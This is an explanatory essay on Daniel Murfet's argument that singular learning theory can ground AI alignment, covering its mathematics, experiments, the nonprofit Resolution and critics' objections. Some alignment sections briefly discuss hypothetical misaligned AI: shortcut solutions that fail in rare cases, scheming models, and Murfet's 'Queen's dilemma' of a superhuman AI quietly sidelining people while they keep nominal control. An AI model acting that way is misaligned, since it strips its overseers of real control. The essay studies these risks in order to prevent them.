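# Daniel Murfet's case for singular learning theory as a foundation for AI alignment

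## Murfet and the theory he builds on

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a branch of mathematical statistics that describes learning in models, such as neural networks, where many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory over more than two decades using algebraic geometry, the study of the shapes that polynomial equations define. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who now works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want), argues that alignment needs a theory of how these systems learn, and that SLT is the best starting point.

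Murfet trained as an algebraic geometer and worked at the University of Melbourne on geometry, mathematical physics and logic. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a podcast interview from May 2024, he recalled opening Watanabe's first book, deciding that geometry could not possibly be useful for statistics, and putting it away. The Go program AlphaGo and an early paper on how networks improve with scale led him to return to it. When the researcher Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel asked him what SLT could offer alignment, he first answered that it could offer nothing. By mid-2023 he had changed his mind. In MATS's *Daniel Murfet*, a short profile, he writes that he left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies SLT to alignment. In 2026 he joined Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, and others in founding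 Resolution, a larger nonprofit that pursues several theoretical routes to alignment. Pirate Wires (2026) dates its founding to June and reports a $160 million commitment from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving a month later.

### Parameters, loss and the posterior

A parameterised model is a family of models, each specified by a setting of adjustable numbers called parameters. A straight line has two parameters, its slope and intercept, while a large language model has billions. Each setting w has a loss L(w), its average error, and the loss landscape is the surface formed by the loss over all possible settings. In SLT, the relevant surface is mostly the one for the full distribution the data come from, which differs slightly from the one computed from a finite sample.

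Bayesian learning assigns a probability to every setting instead of picking one. It starts with a prior, the probabilities before any data arrive, and revises them as samples come in. After n samples, the revised distribution, called the Bayesian posterior, gives each setting w a probability proportional to its prior probability times exp(−nL(w)), where L(w) is the average loss over those samples. Because n multiplies the loss, a small difference in loss that hardly matters after fifty samples can determine which settings are probable after fifty thousand. Engineers train real networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead, and how far the Bayesian results carry over to it is disputed.

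Classical statistics makes two assumptions about such models. The first is that different parameters give different models. The second is that any change to a parameter, however small, alters the model, which technically means that a matrix called the Fisher information has no zero directions. Statisticians call a model regular if both assumptions hold and singular otherwise. As data accumulates, the posterior of a regular model becomes an ever narrower bell curve around the best parameter, and much of a statistics course depends on this.

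Neural networks break both assumptions, even with a single neuron. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the weight coming into the neuron is 2 and the weight going out is 3, a positive input x comes out as 6x. Doubling the incoming weight to 4 and halving the outgoing one to 1.5 still gives 6x. The same holds for multiplying the incoming weight by any positive number and dividing the outgoing weight by that number. A whole curve of weight settings therefore computes the same function, and a small step along that curve doesn't change it.

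Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) proved this observation for ReLU networks of any depth with at least one hidden layer in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*. They showed that the Fisher information has a zero direction at every parameter setting where some hidden neuron has a nonzero incoming weight or bias. The Laplace approximation, the usual way to replace the posterior near its peak with a bell curve, therefore fails because it requires dividing by a quantity that is zero for these networks.

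### Degeneracy and the learning coefficient

Degeneracy means that parameters can change in some directions without changing the model's behaviour or loss. Rescaling is an uninteresting example, because it is possible almost everywhere in a ReLU network and could conceivably be factored out. Murfet told AXRP that SLT is interesting because different solutions within one network have different kinds and amounts of degeneracy, which reflect different ways of modelling the data.

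The learning coefficient, written λ, measures how much room there is around a minimum of the loss. The volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss lies within a small tolerance ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε raised to the power λ. When λ is low, the volume shrinks slowly as ε decreases, which leaves plenty of room around the solution, so it takes little precision to specify. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023), which Murfet co-authored, expresses this in terms of information. Each time the permitted error is halved, specifying the solution takes about λ more bits.

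Murfet illustrates λ with sums of squares. Suppose that the loss near some minimum is x₁² + x₂² + … + x₁₀². The parameter settings within tolerance ε fill a ten-dimensional ball of radius √ε, whose volume is proportional to (√ε)¹⁰, or ε⁵, so λ = 5. Now suppose that the loss near another solution has only eight squares, and the other two parameters don't affect it. Those two contribute a factor to the volume that doesn't depend on ε, and the other eight contribute ε⁴, so λ = 4. In cases like these, λ is half the number of parameters that affect the loss.

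Counting free directions does not always give λ. For example, a model with two parameters a and b and loss a²b² has zero loss whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so its perfect settings form a cross. From the centre, moving along either arm keeps the loss at zero, but any diagonal step raises it. Counting both directions as free would give λ = 0, and treating the model as a regular one with two parameters would give λ = 1. Within the square where a and b run from −1 to 1, the area with loss below ε is 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)). The correct λ is the exponent of ε, which is 1/2, and the logarithm appears because the two arms meet.

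Lau and colleagues give a starker example. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, the perfect settings form the same cross, but λ falls to 1/4 because the loss rises more slowly away from one of the arms. The complexity differs by a factor of two even though the free directions are identical.

For more complicated losses than these, Watanabe used a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. It shows that a change of coordinates can always turn the loss, near its minimum, into a product of powers, which gives λ. For example, take the loss a² + b² and substitute a = u and b = uv. The loss becomes u²(1 + v²), and the change of coordinates stretches area by a factor of |u|. Watanabe's rule adds one to the power of u in the stretching factor and divides by the power of u in the loss. This gives λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, the same as counting the two squares and halving. Watanabe's *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry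 and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) derives two shortcuts with the same method. When two losses involve separate parameters, the λ of their sum is the sum of their λs, and the λ of their product is the smaller of the two.

In a regular model with d parameters, λ is always d/2. In a singular model it also depends on the data, so the same architecture can have a low λ when the pattern to learn is simple and a higher one when it is complicated. Murfet and colleagues saw this in experiments with small networks.

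### The free energy formula and phase transitions

How much posterior probability does a region of the landscape receive? One has to add up exp(−nL) over the region. The bulk of that sum comes from settings whose loss exceeds the region's minimum by no more than about 1/n, because beyond that the exponential dies away. The volume of those settings is about (1/n) to the power λ. The total is therefore about exp(−nL) × n^(−λ), where L now stands for the lowest loss in the region. Taking the negative logarithm gives the region's free energy:

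F ≈ nL + λ log n

The region with the lowest free energy holds the most posterior probability. Inaccuracy adds nL to a region's free energy, and complexity adds λ log n. Since n grows much faster than log n, inaccuracy matters more relative to complexity as data accumulate.

For example, region A might have a loss of 0.10 and λ = 4, while region B is more accurate but more complex, with a loss of 0.09 and λ = 5.

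| Samples n | F of region A | F of region B | Approximate posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28.4 | 32.0 | 37 to 1 for A |
| 647 | 90.6 | 90.6 | even |
| 1,000 | 127.6 | 124.5 | 22 to 1 for B |
| 2,000 | 230.4 | 218.0 | over 200,000 to 1 for B |

At a hundred samples, the worse-fitting solution wins comfortably because it is simpler. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), a position paper Murfet co-wrote, states that in general the switch to the better-fitting solution occurs when n/log n equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss. Here that ratio is 1/0.01 = 100, so the switch occurs near n = 647.

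These calculations omit two lower-order terms of the full formula, one that grows as log log n and one that stays roughly constant, which can change where the switch happens. For example, if the prior were about seven times as dense around A's best settings as around B's, A would gain a constant advantage of 2 and the switch would move out to about n = 880. The formula is exact only in the limit of infinite data, so it only approximates where a switch happens at finite n.

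In SLT, such a switch is called a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing. The posterior of a regular model tightens smoothly around one place, but in a singular model it can stay in one region for a long stretch and then move almost entirely to another over a fairly narrow range of n. The solutions in the new region may be different in kind.

That this follows from an asymptotic formula does not guarantee that it happens in any particular model. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, with Murfet among the authors, went looking for a case. Their network squeezes six input features through two hidden units and then tries to reconstruct them. Each feature gets an arrow in the plane, and in the important solutions the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon. A pentagon leaves one feature out. It has λ = 7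 and loss 0.06874. A hexagon represents all six features, with λ = 8.5 and loss 0.04819. (The extra 1.5 is the old count at work: the hexagon fixes three more parameters, each worth a half.)

The team predicted a switch from pentagon to hexagon at about n = 600. They then sampled from the actual posterior, using ten datasets at each sample size, and saw the switch between 600 and 700. This is good evidence, though from a very small network. With the figures above, the two leading terms alone would put the switch nearer 450, so the lower-order terms matter at this scale. On AXRP, Murfet made the same point about the constant term. Chen and colleagues also warn against drawing conclusions from the agreement below n = 400.

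The same λ governs generalisation, or performance on unseen data. Bayesian prediction averages the predictions of all parameter settings, weighted by the posterior. Watanabe proved that the expected loss of this averaged prediction on new data exceeds the lowest achievable loss by about λ/n. This follows from the free energy formula, since the expected loss on the next sample equals the expected rise in free energy from n samples to n + 1. The complexity term rises by λ log(n + 1) − λ log n, which is close to λ/n.

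For a regular model with a million parameters, the excess would be 500,000/n. For a singular model of the same size it is λ/n, and λ may be far smaller than 500,000, which gives SLT an account of how an enormous network could generalise from a modest amount of data. However, this account applies to Bayesian averaging. Murfet and colleagues point out that with a single best-fitting setting, the excess still falls as 1/n but with a different constant, generally larger than λ.

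The standard proofs of the theorems require a smooth (strictly, analytic) loss, and Murfet and colleagues give a one-parameter ReLU example that fails this condition. The proofs also require relatively finite variance, which holds automatically when the model can represent the true source of the data exactly. Lau and colleagues write that it is unclear how reasonable that assumption is for real data.

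### What Watanabe proved and what Murfet's group added

Watanabe proved nearly all of the theorems so far, as Murfet himself says. He introduced the learning coefficient, λ, in 2001. His books of 2009 and 2018 set out the free energy formula, the λ/n law and the idea of a posterior that jumps between regions. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) gave a way to estimate λ without knowing the true source of the data.

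Murfet's group at Melbourne and its collaborators adapted this theory for deep learning. Watanabe's coefficient describes the best parameters in the whole landscape, which nobody training a large network can expect to find. Lau and colleagues defined a local learning coefficient (LLC), the same quantity restricted to a small ball around whatever minimum training has reached, and proved that smoothly relabelling the parameters does not change it. Murfet describes the idea as implicit in Watanabe's work, but outsiders treat the explicit version as the group's contribution. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) credits the group with making the theory more practical by defining the coefficient locally.

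The group also found a way to estimate the LLC with little compute. They start from the trained weights and let them drift at random, while pulling them towards low loss and back towards the starting point. They then multiply the average rise in loss by n/log n. If the loss hardly rises, the solution is degenerate and the estimate is low. Murfet's colleague Susan Wei and his student Edmund Lau decided to try this use of random drift, a standard approximate sampling method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Murfet told AXRP he had been "extremely pessimistic" that anyone would estimate these coefficients for models with a hundred million parameters. The estimates turned out to be fairly accurate up to that size on deep linear networks, a simplified kind of network for which the true values are known. Nobody knows the true values for language models, and Murfet trusts the changes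 in the estimate during training more than the numbers themselves.

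## Why Murfet thinks alignment needs a theory of learning

Engineers design a bridge, but AI developers train a language model, and its behaviour depends on a learning process that nobody fully understands. Murfet's argument starts from this difference. He wrote in an online discussion that the case for SLT in alignment is just the case for Bayesian statistics in alignment, since SLT is Bayesian statistics without some overly restrictive assumptions. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

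1. Developers obtain AI systems by learning, which means choosing parameters that have high probability given a dataset and a model.
2. Many parameter settings have the same low loss and the same good scores on safety tests.
3. The training data does not fully encode what people intend, or at least nobody can be sure that it does.
4. Whether a system is aligned therefore depends on which of these settings learning selects, since they can behave differently on new inputs.
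5. Bayesian statistics describes this selection, and SLT extends it to models like neural networks.

Murfet concludes that understanding this kind of learning will be useful for alignment, and he expects it to become more relevant as AI improves. Fine-tuning and in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt) are also learning processes, and he expects future models to learn in more sophisticated ways. He sets aside the differences between SGD and Bayesian learning here, but critics take them into account.

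### Which solution does learning select?

The argument depends on there being parameter settings that behave the same on the training data and the tests but differently elsewhere. Having many settings is not enough. Rescaling a ReLU neuron, for example, never changes a network's output, so it makes no difference which of the rescaled settings training finds.

Such settings are easy to construct. Suppose that a model rates answers by a × helpfulness + b × pleasantness, and that every answer in the training data is exactly as pleasant as it is helpful. The loss then depends only on a + b. If the right total is 1, a model with a = 1 and b = 0 rates answers only by helpfulness, while a model with a = 0 and b = 1 rates them only by pleasantness. Both fit the training data equally well, but they give different ratings to an honest answer that is helpful but unpleasant.

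The loss near each of these two models is proportional to (a + b − 1)², so λ is 1/2 for both, and SLT gives no basis for choosing between them. Their relative odds depend on the prior, no matter how much data of the same kind arrives.

If two solutions have equal loss but one has a learning coefficient λ that is lower by Δ, the posterior after n samples favours that one by odds of about n^Δ to 1. After a million samples, a difference of 1/2 gives odds of about 1,000 to 1. So SLT can help predict whether learning finds an aligned or a misaligned solution when the two differ in degeneracy. How often they do is an empirical question.

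A low λ does not simply mean a short description. Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and other alignment researchers had reasoned about which solutions training favours by analogy with short computer programs. Murfet told AXRP that description length is the wrong measure of what a Bayesian posterior favours. He and his student Will Troiani studied programs for a version of the Turing machine, an idealised computer, in which execution can go wrong. In that setting, the posterior somewhat favours programs that tolerate errors, even when they are longer. Murfet sees a possible parallel in language models where one component compensates if another fails, though he calls this speculation.

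### Why perfect data might not be enough

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that training could go wrong even if the data encodes exactly what people intend. They imagine thousands of pages of specification that together make a single aligned behaviour the solution with the lowest loss. A shortcut that complies on most inputs could be much simpler, and by the free energy formula the posterior can give it more weight until there is enough data.

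The amount of data needed depends on how often the shortcut fails. Suppose it fails on one training sample in a million and adds 1 to the loss each time, which raises its average loss by 0.000001. After a billion samples, the two leading terms of the formula still favour the shortcut if its λ is lower by more than about 48, a small difference in a model with billions of parameters. The worry is therefore most serious for behaviour that matters only in rare cases, which includes a lot of safety-relevant behaviour.

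Murfet and Jesse Hoogland, a co-founder of Timaeus, described a similar result in *Embryology of AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Their team trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on a fixed set of regression tasks. Memorising the tasks gave the lowest possible loss, but many of the networks settled on a general method with a higher loss and stayed there for as long as the team trained them. Murfet took this as a sign that "you might not get what you ask for".

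In that experiment the simplification was arguably better than what the data specified. Many people in AI safety expect simplicity to help in general, because a scheming model would need machinery for taking over as well as for its task. Murfet thinks this may be right but doesn't put much confidence in it. His counterexample is the Windrush scandal. After the Second World War, Britain let people from its Caribbean colonies settle without papers, and decades later it began to demand papers for access to services. Officials applied this simple rule and deported some of the people Britain had invited, which was never the intended policy. A simplified policy can therefore do serious harm even when it handles most cases correctly, but the example gives no reason to think that networks usually simplify in harmful ways.

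### From training data to behaviour

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also make a more general case for studying how training works. They argue that most current alignment methods change what a model learns from. Instruction tuning uses tasks paired with good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's preferences between outputs, and Constitutional AI uses a written list of principles. Developers rely on the training process to turn this material into the right behaviour.

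The paper describes that process as a chain in which data shapes the loss landscape, the landscape shapes the course of learning, learning builds structure inside the model, and that structure determines how the model generalises. This account builds on what the authors call the "S4 correspondence", named after four kinds of structure (in the data, the landscape, the learning process and the finished model).

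The data affects the loss landscape by definition, because the loss is an average over the data. A developer who adds more computer code to the data changes the height of the landscape wherever a model's error on code differs from its error on everything else.

The link from the landscape to the course of learning is less certain. The free energy formula provides this link for Bayesian learning. For SGD, Murfet told The Cognitive Revolution that the points where the slope is zero shape the paths around them. A path approaches one of these points, stays near it for a while and then leaves in a particular direction. In the toy network with the pentagon and the hexagon, moving between these points meant growing or shrinking one of the arrows. Large models have such points everywhere, and Murfet said their effect in these models is not well understood.

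As a model learns, it develops internal structure. Small language models first learn which words tend to follow which, then longer sequences, and later more complex skills such as matching nested brackets or continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Researchers can sometimes find the circuit (a group of components working together) that performs a skill. According to the paper, these learned programs are likely to be less clean than ordinary software, and more like a collection of partial programs and rules of thumb.

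The last link, from structure to generalisation, matters most for safety. In one sense the link is obvious, since a model's internal computation produces its output. Murfet and his co-authors make the stronger claim that models with equal loss generalise differently because they contain different algorithms. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, gave the example of small networks that learn modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of clock faces. Researchers have found two distinct algorithms in these networks, and both give the right answers. Which algorithm a network learns may not matter there, but it could matter a great deal in a system acting on its own in unfamiliar conditions.

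SLT's main theorem about generalisation concerns new samples from the same source as the training data, but a deployed system can meet inputs from a very different source. Hoogland called the theorem "a starting point" for a theory of that harder case. According to the paper, the connection between structure and generalisation still needs mathematical clarification.

Reinforcement learning complicates the whole chain, because an agent's actions affect the data it learns from next. Murfet and his coauthors list this as a further challenge. It has become more pressing because developers now use reinforcement learning for much more than final adjustments to a trained model.

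Even if every link holds, developers may not need to understand the links. They could learn by trial and error which data produces which behaviour, as a baker can make good bread without knowing any chemistry. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues respond with the history of the steam engine. Tinkerers built the early engines without much theory. As engineers raised pressures and temperatures, fatal accidents led to government investigations, and safety came to require thermodynamics. The authors think AI will likewise operate far outside the conditions in which people have tested it.

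The steam engine analogy supports the claim that experience alone can stop being enough. But engineers could study a burst boiler and build a better one, so their theory developed alongside the accidents. If a serious AI failure left no chance to try again, the theory would have to come first, and the steam engine is not a precedent for that.

The opposite objection is that the necessary understanding may be out of reach. Murfet and his coauthors cite evidence that large models contain structure people can interpret. This evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, tools that split a network's internal activity into more readable parts. But they concede that the degree of understanding needed for safety may well be intractable.

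### Why capabilities might outlast alignment

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of catastrophe from AI, argued in 2022 that "capabilities generalize further than alignment". Murfet considers this the core technical problem and restated it in terms of data on the podcast AXRP.

Some patterns explain a great deal of a model's data. Soares's example is arithmetic, which applies to any scene with things to count. Murfet suspects that training embeds these patterns more deeply in a model, and that the patterns behind reasoning and planning may be among them. The behaviour that developers add through fine-tuning may be shallower. When the data shifts, for instance from training to deployment, the shallow patterns might break while the deep ones survive, leaving the model competent but no longer aligned.

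Some evidence supports this. Deep linear networks learn the strongest patterns in their data first. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also cite findings that a little more training can undo safety fine-tuning. Neither result is conclusive, because a pattern learned early need not be the one that survives a change in the inputs, and further training disturbs a model differently from unfamiliar inputs.

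Daniel Filan, AXRP's host, suggested that some optimists think the key to alignment is already in the data and developers only have to tap into it. Human norms explain a lot of human writing, so by Murfet's criterion a model trained on that writing might learn them deeply. A model could know what people value without acting on it, but the argument from depth does not by itself show that alignment will be shallow.

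Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that some deep patterns are themselves dangerous. One is that acquiring resources or influence helps with almost any goal. Another comes from a 2024 piece by Murfet, who calls it the "Queen's dilemma". A superhuman AI might learn from its data that people make comparatively poor decisions, and then sideline them without ever openly contradicting them. People would keep formal control, as a constitutional monarch does, but lose actual control.

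Murfet gave AXRP "a motivating story" for how SLT could help with alignment, but said it did not have much support yet. Researchers would train a network and treat its structure as reflecting the patterns in its data. They would trace how each circuit formed, then measure how well it would withstand a change in the data. That measurement would need new geometric measures alongside λ. Murfet said in 2024 that he had ideas for all of this, but that it was hard to say exactly how it would help with alignment.

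### Why theory rather than more experiments?

Murfet told AXRP that progress in capabilities had needed essentially no theory, whereas alignment had not gained very much from experiments. He thinks deep learning worked because it was in some sense easy, in that large networks learn well if people do some fairly sensible things. He suspects this success has made researchers too confident about alignment, which may be a different kind of problem and "theoretically blocked". He also acknowledged that the big labs, which are betting on experiments, might be right.

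The contrast suggests that alignment needs theory but doesn't prove it. Success without theory in one field is weak evidence about another, and progress in alignment could also be slow because the field is young. Murfet said he would value theory less if the labs' experiments began to make real progress on the core problems while capabilities stalled.

Murfet's better argument is that experiments grounded in a fundamental theory have far more "inductive strength" than isolated ones, meaning that they support more empirical conclusions. A surprising result about one network supports conclusions about that network and perhaps a few like it, while a result that confirms a general theory also supports the theory's other predictions. For example, predicting when a tiny network will switch from a pentagon to a hexagon has no practical use in itself, but the switch is evidence for a formula that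 covers a very large class of models.

This advantage depends on the theory's assumptions. If large networks trained by SGD depart too far from Bayesian learning, we learn little about them by confirming the formula in a toy model.

### Could the theory make AI more dangerous?

A theory of how data shapes a network could also help people build more powerful networks. The position paper strengthens this worry by describing alignment methods as largely ordinary training with different data. Anyone who could choose data that makes a model honest could presumably use the same knowledge to make it better at planning.

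When Filan put the objection to him, Murfet said he remained very uncertain. He thought the risk depended on whether AI progress will stall without a deep insight into learning. If it will, SLT might supply that insight, and the research would be risky. If AI can reach dangerous levels without it, SLT adds little to the danger. Murfet leaned towards going ahead, because it would be "extremely embarrassing" to face catastrophe and then discover that a fairly small number of people could have averted it by thinking hard for a few years. He said a plateau in capabilities would make him reconsider.

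No such plateau has appeared since. The founders of Resolution point to the rapid improvement of coding agents since late 2025, and to AI's disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. By Murfet's reasoning, this makes the research look safer than it did in 2024. But a theory could still speed up progress that doesn't depend on it, and Murfet admitted he had no systematic way of weighing the two effects. Resolution plans to publish openly and quickly by default, after reviewing each piece of work for possible misuse.

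### Resolution's bet

In Resolution's 2026 launch statement, Murfet, Irving and the other founders argue for theory because superintelligence may arrive within a few years, and they think the AI labs' experimental programmes are unlikely to show in advance that it will be safe. Before anyone trains a system, they want more confidence that it will be aligned. That requires principled reasons to expect that good behaviour in controlled settings will carry over to settings that nobody can control.

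The founders do not expect to prove that neural networks are safe. One of their aims is to use SLT to improve the scientific understanding of deep learning. Another is to prove that certain training methods become acceptably safe given enough time and data, under assumptions that real training may not meet. They would then try to bring real training closer to those assumptions. They write that all of their bets could fail.

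They also plan to use AI heavily in their own research, and think theory will help them distinguish real progress from apparent progress. They consider a proof worth a thousand experiments, but acknowledge that the proofs will concern simplified models, so experiments will always be useful.

Coefficient Giving, Resolution's only funder so far, gave it $108 million of its $160 million outright. The other $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring and its need for computing power. The founders hope to have 40 to 80 staff within two years of the launch. They first called the organisation Sequent, but a software verification startup already had that name. Irving said the new name refers partly to the resolution of singularities, the subject of Hironaka's theorem.

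Some people who share the founders' fears think the project is out of reach. In August 2026 Irving debated one of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was among the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence. According to gustaf's transcript (2026), Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

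The founders write that SLT "might give us the knobs", meaning when to intervene in training to influence a model most, but not the settings, meaning what the model's behaviour should be. They look to scalable oversight for the settings. This is a family of methods in which AI systems help people judge the work of other AI systems. In the example of helpfulness and pleasantness, a theory of learning might show when during training to add answers that are helpful but unpleasant. Someone would still have to rate those answers correctly, which gets harder once the model's answers draw on knowledge the raters lack.

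## Does the theory describe trained neural networks better than its rivals?

SLT's theorems describe how the Bayesian posterior changes as the number of samples grows towards infinity. SGD follows a single path through the loss landscape and never computes a posterior. Critics disagree with Murfet about how much a theory of Bayesian learning reveals about networks trained with SGD.

Murfet concedes that nobody has proved a connection between SGD and the posterior. He told AXRP that the step from "more samples" to "more training" has no rigorous justification, and that he didn't expect anyone to settle the relation soon. His group works from the conjecture that when SGD moves abruptly from one plateau to another, the posterior also switches between the corresponding regions at some sample size. In the pentagon-and-hexagon network, SGD seemed to favour the same solutions as the posterior.

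The conjecture is easiest to use when two solutions lie close together. Suppose training could take either of two next steps, and one lowers the loss more but adds more complexity. SLT predicts which step the posterior favours, and researchers can check whether SGD takes it. If the solutions lie far apart, the outcome depends on the whole path of training, and Murfet thinks a Bayesian prediction is much harder to make. This is a problem for the alignment argument if aligned and misaligned solutions are far apart.

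Murfet also argues that the LLC is worth measuring whether or not SGD resembles Bayesian learning. It describes how the loss responds to changes in the weights, which is a fact about the network however it was trained. If the LLC keeps tracking structure that researchers can confirm by other means, he expects the missing proof to seem "a little bit academic". This is a good defence of the LLC as a measuring instrument, but it doesn't show that the free energy formula predicts which solution SGD will find. The argument for using SLT in alignment relies on that prediction.

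### How researchers estimate the LLC

The random drift that Murfet's group uses to estimate the LLC samples settings w near the trained setting w\*, with probability roughly proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − ‖w − w\*‖² / 2σ²)

Here σ controls how far the samples can stray from w\*. The estimate is then

λ̂ = nβ × (average of L(w) − L(w\*))

where β is usually 1/log n. The formula works because the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum grows as ε to the power λ. If each of those settings counts in proportion to exp(−nβε), the average excess loss comes out at λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ recovers λ. For example, with a million samples nβ is about 72,400, so an average rise in loss of 0.001 gives an estimate of about 72.

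The LLC is difficult to estimate because the estimate relies on sampling. Murfet doubts that anyone will ever model the full posterior of a large network accurately, but he suggests that the LLC may depend only on a strong signal that crude sampling can pick up. Estimates also depend on the sampler's settings. Lau and colleagues found that the right step size varies with the local geometry, even between networks of the same size. *From Global to Local* (2025) reports that samplers with adaptive step sizes gave the best estimates in tests on networks with ten million parameters.

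### What the experiments have found

Deep linear networks are the best test of the estimator, because the mathematician Miki Aoyagi derived their true learning coefficients. These networks multiply an input by one matrix after another, with no nonlinear steps. Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on about a hundred of them at each of several sizes, with up to 20 layers. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, found that the estimates matched the true values in networks of up to 100 million parameters. They also compared their method with an older one that needs more computation, and got nearly identical results on small ReLU networks.

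Deep linear networks learn the strongest patterns in their data first, and the LLC jumps each time they learn another, as SLT predicts. But Murfet warned that these networks are less degenerate than nonlinear ones in important ways, and that extending the result to deep learning in general is "a big leap".

The true LLC values of a language model are unknown, so Murfet's group tracked changes in the estimate when it studied a model of about three million parameters. Murfet told AXRP that the model's training fell into four or five stages, each with different content, and that the loss curve mostly didn't show them. Preliminary results for GPT-2 Small, which has about 160 million parameters, looked similar. He was not certain that phase transitions matter in very large models. Such a model learns many things at once, so its loss can keep falling as it memorises the names of US presidents,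 even while another skill has stalled. Any stages would then be confined to some of the weights or data.

To look for such local stages, researchers can freeze every weight except those in one component and estimate that component's LLC. Wang and colleagues did this in 2025 for attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in the text to another. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method detected heads taking on different roles during training. These transformer studies are evidence that the LLC changes when structure forms. They don't show that the posterior switches regions at the same time, and the models are tiny by current standards.

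Elliott and colleagues, including Murfet, extended the theory to reinforcement learning. They replaced the loss with regret, the gap between an agent's expected reward and the highest expected reward it could achieve, and proved a version of the free energy formula. Their proof assumes that no run can receive more reward than the best policy receives on average from the same start, which rules out many environments that involve luck.

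They tested the theory on a simulated mouse looking for cheese in an open grid of 11 by 11 squares. The cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random square in the rest. The team estimated the LLC in 25 independently trained networks, which went through three stages:

| Behaviour | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
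| Heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if possible | 126 | 47 |
| Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

At each transition the regret dropped sharply and the LLC rose. A developer who stopped training at the middle stage would have a mouse that seeks the corner instead of the cheese it was meant to seek.

This result fits SLT, but it also fits most other theories in which networks learn simple behaviour before complex behaviour. The team chose training settings that most often produced both transitions, and under some other settings the mouse skipped the middle stage. A more distinctive finding is that the LLC slowly fell during the last stage while the behaviour hardly changed, which suggests that SGD kept drifting towards more degenerate weights for the same policy. But the experiment followed SGD, not the posterior, and Elliott and colleagues describe the relation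 between the two as an open problem.

### Does a low learning coefficient mean good generalisation?

Joar Skalse (2023) argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that SLT would not explain generalisation even if networks were perfect Bayesian learners. Skalse doesn't object to treating SGD as Bayesian, because SGD and Bayesian learning behave similarly in experiments. A polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 data points will probably do badly on new points, whereas a neural network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, does well on new images. Skalse argues that one can give the polynomial redundant parameters, so that SLT applies to it too, without making it generalise any better.

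λ depends on how a model represents a function as well as on the function itself. If a model outputs ax and the correct output is always zero, the loss is proportional to a², so λ = 1/2. If the model outputs a³x instead, it can represent exactly the same functions, but the loss is proportional to a⁶ and λ falls to 1/6. A low λ therefore doesn't guarantee a function that people would consider simple, or one that is likely to be right.

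Skalse's example is a model with fifteen parameters for polynomials up to x⁴, fitted to the single data point (1, 1). The coefficient of x⁴ is a product of five parameters. Skalse claims that λ is lower for a complicated solution than for a simple one. The example as stated doesn't show this, because the loss depends only on the polynomial's value at x = 1, which the constant term shifts directly, so λ is 1/2 at every parameter setting that fits the point exactly. Murfet wasn't sure which solution had the lower λ, but he agreed that someone could build a model with the property Skalse wanted.

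In his reply, Murfet said that SLT comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all. Why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data is a different question, and he said SLT was far from answering it. Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism. Murfet added that Watanabe's theorems do reduce the question to a more specific one. For a single setting drawn from the posterior, the expected loss on new data is about

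L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

where L₀ is roughly the lowest loss available and ν, the singular fluctuation, is a second quantity from the theory. One can then ask why L₀, λ and ν are small for neural networks on natural data. Murfet said he didn't know much about that. He saw the value of SLT in understanding phase transitions and emerging structure, where Skalse also expected it to help.

Skalse prefers the explanation that most parameter settings of a neural network give simple functions, so even picking settings at random until one fits the data would usually find a simple function. This explanation is specific to neural networks, while SLT's theorems are more general. So nobody can deduce from the theorems alone whether an honest model has a lower λ than a deceptive one. Alignment researchers would have to calculate or measure the difference for each architecture and dataset.

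### The objection from finite data

*Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, a 2026 LessWrong post, accepts that free energy governs Bayesian generalisation and that λ̂ is worth measuring. But it denies that λ̂ mainly reflects singularities, the points where the set of perfect settings crosses itself or degenerates in some other way. It argues that other features of the landscape matter more at realistic amounts of data. A related post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning, but not the thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, says the errors in SLT's approximation at finite data could be exponentially large in something like the number of parameters.

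The 2026 post considers a network with one input, 128 hidden neurons and 256 weights that must learn to output zero. Any output it produces by mistake is a sum of Hermite polynomials, curves that get more wiggly as their index k increases. The wigglier curves contribute very little to the loss, roughly exp(−c√k) for some constant c. With n samples, contributions much smaller than 1/n make no practical difference, so only about (log n)² of the curves matter, and the effective complexity can't be much higher than that. It keeps growing with the data, whereas the free energy formula treats λ as fixed. The author ran a sampling experiment and found growth of this kind.

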